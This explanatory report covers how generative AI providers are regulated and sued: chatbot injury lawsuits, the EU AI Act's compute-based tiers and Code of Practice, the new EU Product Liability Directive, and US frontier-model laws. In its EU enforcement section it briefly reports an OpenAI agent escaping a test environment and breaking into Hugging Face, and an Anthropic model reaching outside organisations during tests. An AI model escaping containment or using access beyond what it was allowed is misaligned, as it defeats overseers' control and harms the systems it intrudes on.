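# Scaling the duties of generative AI providers to risk, and when documented safety controls should limit liability

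## How generative AI providers are regulated and sued

Generative AI, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Legislatures in the United States and Europe have begun to write rules for the companies that make it, while injured users and state governments are suing those companies under much older law. Lawmakers face the linked questions of how far a company's duties should grow with the risk it creates, and whether a company whose records show it took sensible precautions deserves some protection when it is sued or fined.

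In a hypothetical case, a company trains a chatbot model and sells access to it. Another firm builds the model into a dieting app, instructs it to act like a cheerful coach, and advertises the app to people who want to lose weight quickly. A user who takes insulin asks for a plan, and the chatbot tells her to go three days without food without asking about medication. She follows the plan, collapses, and spends a week in hospital.

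The company that trained the model is the provider, a term for any company that develops a generative AI model or offers one under its own name. The dieting firm is the deployer, because it uses a provider's model in its own product. Often there is no separate deployer. OpenAI, for example, both makes the models behind ChatGPT and runs ChatGPT.

The duties each firm might owe the user depend largely on what it controls. The provider chose the training methods, decided which requests the model should refuse, and can correct a fault for every customer at once, so it could owe a duty to test for dangerous medical advice and tell deployers the results. The deployer knew its customers were dieters and could have added a question about medication or a plain warning. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* also lists the cloud company that hosts a model and the user who gives it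 a task among those who might share the blame. The AI LEAD Act, a bill two US senators introduced in September 2025, would settle part of this by statute. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that developers would be liable for defective AI systems, and deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The dieting firm's liability could then depend on whether a page of coaching instructions is a substantial modification.

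### Duties before harm, liability after it

Some legal duties apply before anything goes wrong. A statute may require a provider to test a model, publish a safety plan, label AI output or report serious incidents. Such a duty is a deployment obligation if it applies when a provider releases a model or service or keeps it available. A regulator can fine a provider that skips a required report even if nobody came to harm. California already requires safety frameworks and incident reports from developers of the most powerful models, and New York has enacted a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

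Liability, by contrast, applies after harm has occurred. The hospitalised user sues, and a court decides whether the companies must pay her damages. She does not need an AI statute to sue. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls American regulation before harm "anemic" and expects the common law of torts, the judge-made law of civil wrongs, to govern the field until that changes. He also thinks liability alone is a poor instrument, because a company that investigates a danger may create evidence that can be used against it.

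State attorneys general can also sue on the public's behalf. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a co-defendant (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Eight more states filed coordinated but separate suits on 14 October. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states cite whistleblowers' warnings and allege that OpenAI broke a pledge to give safety research more computing power. Documentation can therefore hurt a provider as well as help it, because a written commitment that the provider did not carry out is useful evidence for the plaintiffs.

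### Negligence and product defects

Most of the private suits combine two kinds of claim. To win in negligence, a plaintiff must prove four things:

- Duty: the defendant owed her reasonable care, meaning the level of precaution a court expects of a sensible company in the same position.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than that.
- Causation: the lack of care brought about the injury, and the injury was a foreseeable kind of result.
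- Harm: she suffered a loss for which the law gives compensation.

The dieting app's user can easily prove harm, but proving breach is hard because she would have to find out what the provider tested, what complaints it received and what a sensible company would have done about them. Causation could also be difficult to prove if her doctor had told her never to fast.

Ramakrishnan regards negligence as the only tort that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, but he notes that courts impose a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. If the app had persuaded the user to give up her savings rather than skip meals, she might have had no negligence claim, however careless the provider was.

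Under strict product liability, a plaintiff can win by showing that a product was defective and that the defect injured her, without proving that the maker was careless. American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer design that the maker could feasibly have adopted. A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning.

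Neither test was written with language models in mind. The dieting app's user could argue that a safer design would have asked about medication. A claim about the model itself is harder to make, because no programmer wrote the sentence that injured her. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) suggests that arguments about feasible alternative designs may fit such systems badly for this reason.

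Documented controls are the safety measures that a provider has written down and can show it carried out. They are central to a negligence case, which is about the provider's conduct, but under strict product liability a jury may find the product defective despite them.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

A federal judge in Florida issued the fullest ruling so far, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in May 2025. A mother sued after her teenage son died by suicide. He had formed an attachment to a character on Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented personalities. The judge let most of the mother's claims go forward. On negligence, the judge held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public and were in a position to control it. On product liability, she treated the app as a product when the claims arose from defects in the app,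 such as missing age checks, but not when they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* calls that distinction illusory, arguing that nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. The post also objects to the judge's remark that she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech, which bears on whether the First Amendment protects it. Lawyers also disagree about how much the ruling settled. The National Law Review reads it as a finding that the chatbot was a product for the purposes of those claims, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The more cautious reading seems safer, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. *Garcia*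 therefore establishes little beyond what a plaintiff may try to prove. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the plaintiff had to prove the allegations.

The judge in *Garcia* also allowed a claim that Google, which did not run the app, was liable as the maker of a component part because it had allegedly contributed the underlying model and helped integrate it. Eric Goldman's blog warns that on this reasoning, any company that supplies a language model for someone else's product could be strictly liable for harm the product causes. The provider in the dieting case would clearly be exposed to such a claim.

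The judge also relied on an allegation that Google employees had raised concerns about the technology in 2021, which she thought could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. She could not yet consider any steps Google later took to address those concerns, because defendants present their evidence at a later stage. A court may therefore see a provider's internal safety concerns well before it sees evidence of how the provider responded.

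A San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and reached the market without adequate safety testing. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service". If the court accepts that label, the strict product liability claims could fail, leaving the plaintiffs with negligence claims. By August the judge had appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, as MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Four more suits followed in October, and the group behind them expects them to join the same proceeding.

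Other courts have mostly ruled on preliminary points. In April 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged Stein-Erik Soelberg's delusions. Courthouse News reported that the argument was about a parallel case in state court, not the merits. In July Google failed to end a defamation suit over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In September OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT had encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. A newer suit concerns AI provided through a school.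 In Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, parents allege that Google negligently released a dangerous version of Gemini on school-issued laptops.

No chatbot injury case appears to have reached a jury verdict by early December 2026. The nearest comparison is a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, which Herrera (2026) describes in *The lawyer who beat Meta in a landmark addiction trial*. Chatbot plaintiffs use similar arguments about addictive design. Courts have not settled whether chatbot providers can use Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from claims over content that other people post.

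The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, before anyone has settled what normal practice is. To make this easier, Ramakrishnan proposes that a plaintiff who proves a model plainly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without further evidence of breach. Europe is moving towards easier claims through legislation. A product-liability directive that covers defective commercial AI software is due to take effect in December 2026.

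### Why obeying a regulation does not usually end a lawsuit

Suppose a statute required the provider in the dieting case to test its model for advice on weapons and suicide, and the provider did so thoroughly. In an ordinary American lawsuit, the jury may hear about those tests and give them weight, but still decide that a sensible company would have tested medical advice as well. Compliance with a safety regulation is evidence of care, or of a sound design, but it is not conclusive. Courts usually treat a regulation as a minimum, and its drafters may not have considered the danger that injured the plaintiff. The main exception is when a federal law displaces state claims altogether.

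Courts treat industry custom in much the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time.

Violating a safety rule can affect a negligence case more than complying with one. In many states, a defendant who violates a safety statute automatically breaches its duty of care, a doctrine known as negligence per se. The mother in *Garcia* made such a claim under a Florida law on simulated sexual conduct with minors online, and the judge let it proceed.

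### Forms of safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a party from some legal consequence that would ordinarily apply, if the party meets stated conditions. US copyright law, for example, protects websites that remove infringing uploads on notice. For AI providers, the condition might be a certificate from an independent verifier (an outside body that checks a provider's controls) or proof that the provider followed its own written policy. The table is ordered from the strongest protection to the weakest.

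| Form | Who must prove what | In the dieting case |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | The provider shows that it met the conditions; proof of carelessness then makes no difference. | The provider produces its certificate and the judge dismisses the claim, perhaps before trial. |
| Affirmative defence | The user proves her claim; the provider must raise the defence and prove every part of it. | The provider proves that it had a policy on medical advice and followed it. The user recovers nothing. |
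| Rebuttable presumption | The provider proves the fact that raises the presumption; the user must then overturn it. | The court assumes that care was reasonable until the user shows, for instance, that staff ignored complaints about fasting plans. |
| Limit on damages | The user proves her claim; the provider proves that it qualifies for the limit. | The user recovers her hospital costs but no punitive damages. |
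| Regulator's promise not to penalise | The provider satisfies the regulator; the user's burden in court stays the same. | The agency drops its fine and the user's lawsuit continues. |

The order is only a rough guide, because the conditions for each protection matter as much as its form. An immunity that few providers qualify for may protect less than a presumption that almost any provider can claim. A presumption of reasonable care may also give providers little extra protection in a negligence case, where the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness, unless the statute requires unusually strong evidence to overturn it. The presumption would not, by its own terms, be a defense to a strict product liability claim.

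If a statute protects only the provider, the injured user can still sue the deployer, in this case the dieting firm, which may have less money and less power to correct the model.

### Four possible bases for tiers

A law can sort providers or models into tiers, each with its own duties, based on a trigger. A trigger is a measured fact, such as revenue or number of users.

One possible basis is capability. A provider whose model can help design a pathogen might have to run tests that the maker of a recipe chatbot does not. Another is business model. A company that sells companionship to teenagers by subscription could face different rules from one that licenses a model to accountants. Duties could also depend on the user base, with stricter requirements for a chatbot with fifty million monthly users than for the same chatbot with five thousand. A fourth possible basis is market impact, meaning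 how far other businesses depend on a provider. If hundreds of health apps run on the model behind the dieting app, one fault in that model could affect customers of all of them.

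## The EU AI Act: training compute and a voluntary code

The European Union's AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers, mainly by capability. It treats training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) as a first sign of capability, because a provider can estimate compute before anyone tests the finished model. Business model, user numbers and market impact matter less.

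The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

### Who counts as a provider

A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks competently, and other firms can build it into their own products. The model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market, "whether for payment or free of charge". *Obligations on GPAI providers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, adds that a company places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system. OpenAI would therefore still have the duties if it offered only ChatGPT and never sold access to the model behind it.

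The Act would call the dieting firm from the earlier example the provider of an AI *system*, because it offers an app under its own name. A "deployer" would be someone who uses the finished app professionally, such as a clinic. The firm would take on the duties of a *model* provider only if it retrained the model heavily. In July 2025, the Commission issued guidelines that set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original model.

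Training compute is commonly approximated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the dieting firm only gave this model a page of coaching instructions, it would use no training compute. If it trained the model further on 100 million tokens of coaching conversations, it would use about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. The one-third line for this model is 4 × 10^24 operations, more than thirty thousand times higher.

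### Duties for all models and for the most capable

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of July 2026, lists the duties of every model provider. A provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to regulators on request. It must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content.

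The dieting firm would benefit from the duty to inform. If a provider knew its model gave poor advice on fasting and didn't tell the firm, it would have trouble arguing that the firm had a good understanding of the model's limits. A firm that thinks a provider has broken these rules can complain to the Commission, which describes the procedure in *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*.

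Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights, among other things. The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, also requires that the harm can spread "at scale across the value chain". Providers must test these models, including by trying to provoke unwanted behaviour, assess and reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

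| Model | Technical documentation and information for other firms | Copyright policy and training summary | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| No systemic risk, offered commercially | Yes | Yes | No |
| No systemic risk, free and open source | No | Yes | No |
| Systemic risk, whatever the licence or price | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How a model enters the upper tier

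A model usually enters the upper tier because of its training compute. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which put it in that tier. The 200-billion-parameter model in the example would just exceed this threshold. The Commission can change the threshold as training methods improve, but it was still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51* after the amendments of July 2026.

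The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With that notification, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. A provider might show that a costly training run went badly and produced a model well behind the leaders. Pointing to strong safeguards around a highly capable model seems unlikely to succeed, because safeguards help the provider meet the duties of the upper tier but do not take it out of that tier.

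The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks, its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
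- its number of registered end users.

Under Annex XIII, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the market through its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This is the closest the Act comes to a trigger based on market impact, but it settles only one criterion. A modest model that 10,000 restaurants use to write menus would stay in the lower tier unless the Commission decided that its capabilities or impact matched those of the leading models.

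A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The Commission has defended its discretion by arguing that compute can miss some dangers. In its question-and-answer page, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it notes that models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks through their reach or through the software that developers build around them.

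### How charging money changes the duties

A provider does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other firms if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. Anyone can inspect and modify such a model, so outsiders can learn much of what the documents would have contained. The provider must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary, because published parameters reveal little about whose work went into the training data.

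The licence must allow people to use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that permit only research or require a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users.

The provider also loses the exemption if it makes money from the model. Under the Act's recitals, which explain its articles, this covers more than charging a direct price. It can include selling technical support with the model, or asking users for personal data that the provider does not need for security or compatibility. Uploading the model to a public repository does not count. Two companies could therefore owe different duties for identical models if one of them sells access through a paid platform.

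The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A company that gives away a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations owes the full set of duties, because a model that can help somebody attack a power grid is just as dangerous when it is free. The provider of an open model is also less able to correct a fault, since it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### The rejected tier for systems "at scale"

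The Act nearly had a tier based on number of users. In October 2023, while trying to reconcile their drafts, negotiators for the national governments and the European Parliament considered common duties for all "foundation models", then the term for large models that others build on. "Very capable" models would have had extra duties, and "general purpose AI systems at scale", meaning systems with a great many users, would have had a separate set.

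Google argued for dropping the at-scale tier in a lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). It said that nobody had identified a specific risk the tier would address, and that the tier would overlap with the rules for very capable models. Its main objection was to using user numbers as a measure. Google argued that a provider learns its user numbers only after release, and that they keep changing. A handful of users in critical jobs could do more damage with a model than millions who use it for trivial tasks, and people who intend harm will look for a suitable tool whether or not it is popular. Google added that users are hard to count when a model is built into many other companies' products.

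The case for the tier starts from the point, which Google partly conceded, that known risks may become more likely to cause harm as more people use a system. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous fasting advice once in every million conversations, and each user has ten conversations a month. With 5,000 users, the fault would appear about once in twenty months. With fifty million users, it would appear about 500 times a month. The model's capabilities are the same in both cases, so a tier based on capability alone would treat the two providers alike, although the larger one has much more reason to look for the fault and more money to pay for the search.

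Google's argument is therefore more persuasive for deliberate catastrophes, which one capable user may be able to cause, than for ordinary injuries. Lawmakers can also address the timing problem by having duties begin some months after a service passes a threshold, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for large online platforms.

In November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy made the negotiations harder by opposing binding rules for foundation models and proposing codes of conduct instead. The December deal left out the at-scale tier and kept user numbers only as criteria for designation. Google had recommended judging models by performance, as crash tests do for cars, and leaving the details to voluntary codes. The final Act makes capability the legal test and gives a code a large role, but it also keeps the compute threshold, which Google and many others have criticized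 as a poor guide to risk.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act states its duties for general-purpose models broadly. A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, supplies the detail. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) summarises the Code's three chapters.

Signatories of the transparency chapter fill in a standard form for each model, with details such as its intended uses, training data and energy consumption. They keep the form for at least ten years and have 14 days to answer requests from firms that build on the model. Under the copyright chapter, their web crawlers must not bypass paywalls and must respect machine-readable notices from site owners who do not want their work used. Signatories must also give rights holders a contact point for complaints.

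The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and is much more demanding. Before release, a signatory writes a framework that sets out measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its models have not yet reached. It then tests the model and decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for dangers the tests may have missed. If the risk is unacceptable, it must restrict the model, add safeguards or hold it back. Also before release, it reports on these steps to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It gives independent evaluators free access to the model. It must report serious incidents quickly, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure, and keep its safety records for ten years.

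A provider that follows this chapter will have extensive documented controls, but the provider itself proposes the risk levels, chooses many of the tests and decides what level of risk is acceptable. It must justify those choices to the AI Office.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three chapters of the Code in 2025. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it.

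### What signing earns

Signing the Code makes a provider's dealings with the Commission easier. The provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate that it meets its duties, so the AI Office mainly checks whether the provider has kept its commitments. If the Commission later fines the provider, it must take those commitments into account when setting the amount.

The Code is nevertheless a weak safe harbour because, by its own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, offer firmer protection. A provider that follows one is presumed to conform with the duties the standard covers. Providers may use the Code to demonstrate compliance only until such a standard is published.

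A company that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta must do this for all its duties, and xAI for its duties on documentation and copyright. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information. The Commission therefore uses the Code as its standard even for companies that have not signed it. A proposal in Illinois would accept compliance with the Code as compliance with a state law.

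### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act gives an injured person no right to compensation. In the EU the dieting app's user would sue under national law, which from 9 December 2026 must follow a new Product Liability Directive. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date and expressly includes software and AI. Liability is strict, so the user would not need to prove carelessness. She could sue the dieting firm as maker of the app and the provider as maker of a defective component. She could claim for bodily injury or medically recognised psychological harm, but not for purely financial loss. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so a developer's business model affects its liability as well as its regulatory duties.

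Under the directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence.

It is uncertain whether Articles 53 and 55 contain requirements of this kind. Article 53 requires a copyright policy, but the lack of one has nothing to do with a user's week in hospital. A failure to test under Article 55 is more relevant, but that article concerns large-scale risks, and the provider could argue that one user's collapse is a different sort of harm. Breaking a commitment in the Code would not be enough by itself, because the Code is voluntary.

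The Act's separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices, look more like conventional safety requirements, but the 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, delayed them. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and August 2028 for those that form part of regulated products. Claimants will therefore be unable to cite a breach of those rules for almost all of the directive's first year.

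Compliance brings no matching presumption in the company's favour. Courts consider safety requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, so having met them is useful evidence for a provider, much as it would be in an American court. The directive offers a complete defence only in narrower circumstances. A provider can escape liability if the law required the feature that made the product defective, but this would rarely help a chatbot provider, since no EU rule requires a model to give bad medical advice. A provider also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although member states may restrict this defence. Thorough test records could support it, but the provider's own ignorance is not enough. A component maker can also escape liability if the defect came from the design of the finished product, so the provider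 might blame the dieting firm's coaching instructions.

Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can also order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, including its records, with protection for trade secrets. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages companies from investigating dangers. That concern applies less to the EU's upper tier, because Article 55 requires a provider to test its model and document the testing.

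European law therefore rewards documented controls mainly when a provider faces the regulator. In a lawsuit they are evidence for both sides.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order a provider to correct problems. It can also fine a provider 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Stan also reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, which is a small team to examine the work of several of the world's richest companies (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

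The AI Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 51 and 53. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, it added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December. Providers whose systems were on the market before August also received four extra months, until the same date, to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

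The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevented theft of their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. A company that ignores a request receives a second one, and can be fined if it fails to answer that.

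The first serious dispute concerns two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during tests. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could restrict or even recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered such a remark new in connection with specific incidents. By mid-October the AI Office had judged the documents volunteered by both companies to be insufficient and had sent the companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Further questions followed in November about how many incidents had happened and what the companies had changed.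 Both companies had signed the whole Code, so signing evidently does not prevent regulatory scrutiny after a serious incident.

The Commission had opened no formal case by early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

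A case may depend on whether the Act covers this conduct. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Several lawyers have concluded that the Act does not cover them. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's argument would be easier to make about a model that was already on sale in the EU, because its provider clearly owed the Article 55 duties at the time. If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the EU's strictest tier of duties does not apply before release, when a company knows least about what its model can do.

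Three campaign groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, raised a different concern in an open letter to EU leaders (described in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and compute. A provider that understated its compute could stay in the lower tier until somebody noticed.

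## American frontier laws: compute, revenue and spending

American legislators also start from training compute, but they add the size of the provider's business as a second trigger. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models above a compute threshold set by law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would replace much of what the three states require and would sort providers by their AI spending as well as their revenue.

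### The three state laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets two tiers of developer. A company is a "frontier developer" if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The provider of the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would have the full set of EU duties but none of California's, whatever its revenue.

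SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that gives dangerous dieting advice to one user at a time falls outside the definition, even if it eventually puts hundreds of people in hospital.

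| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Fines and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; "large" if annual revenue also exceeds $500 million | All: publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days. Large: also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation; in force since 1 January 2026 |
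| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same two thresholds | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report a serious incident | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Safety framework, transparency and incident reports, plus an annual outside audit | Signed on 6 July 2026 |

A large developer in California explains in its framework how it tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model and protects the model from theft. The state does not set an acceptable level of risk, but its attorney general can seek a fine if the company departs from what it published. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to promise little. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) nevertheless argues that mandatory disclosure is the right place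 to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

Under a disclosure law, officials get most of their information from the provider or from employees who speak up. The Illinois audit adds an outsider with access to the records, who might find, for instance, that a test described in the framework never took place. The audit may not improve the framework, however, because a weak framework can pass if the auditor only checks whether the provider kept its own promises. California's legislators considered requiring annual audits from 2030 but removed the requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

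### The liability provisions that lawmakers dropped

None of the three state laws appears to protect a provider from lawsuits by injured people, though SB 3444, a separate Illinois bill, would. The three laws don't make those lawsuits much easier either. In California and New York, the attorney general enforces the main duties, and a private person cannot sue over a missing report. An injured person must rely on ordinary tort law and may be able to use the provider's published framework as evidence.

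An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" and letting the attorney general sue when a violation caused death, injury or property damage. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting in part that a law based on a model's size and cost could overlook smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous. SB 53 kept a compute threshold but dropped the duty of care.

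New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fines by 90% and brought the act close to SB 53. Lawmakers in both states dropped a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk but kept duties to write and publish documents and to be truthful in them.

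### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. It developed from a much longer discussion draft they released in June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses California's definition of catastrophic risk with small changes. It creates three tiers of providers, and those in a higher tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

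| Tier | Trigger | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; commission an annual audit; register and disclose major owners; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
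| Very large frontier developer | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed independent verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The first tier has no revenue or spending threshold. A company enters it when it starts a large enough training run, which may be months before it has anything to sell. The compute total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original run. The text does not make clear whether a small firm enters the tier by fine-tuning another company's frontier model, a problem the EU's one-third guideline was meant to solve.

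An event can be a critical safety incident even if it hurts no one. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) counts, as does "loss of control" of a model, a term the bill does not define. The OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the provider must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Breaking most of these duties carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

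The annual audit in the second tier serves a different purpose from the verifier's assessment in the third. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its own framework. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the findings. Under the bill, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, must also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so companies could not promise as little as they liked.

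Under the bill, the verifier must decide whether the company's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A model meets this standard if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $100 million. If the company can make a good case for $5 billion in benefits, a verifier who simply compared the two figures would have to approve the model. The bill does not tell verifiers how to treat deaths, or benefits that go mainly to shareholders when other people bear the risk.

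A bad assessment would not automatically stop a release. The company would have 14 days to describe what it will do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that is adequate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the bill lets companies weigh the costs and benefits themselves, even though they have a strong incentive to release risky systems.

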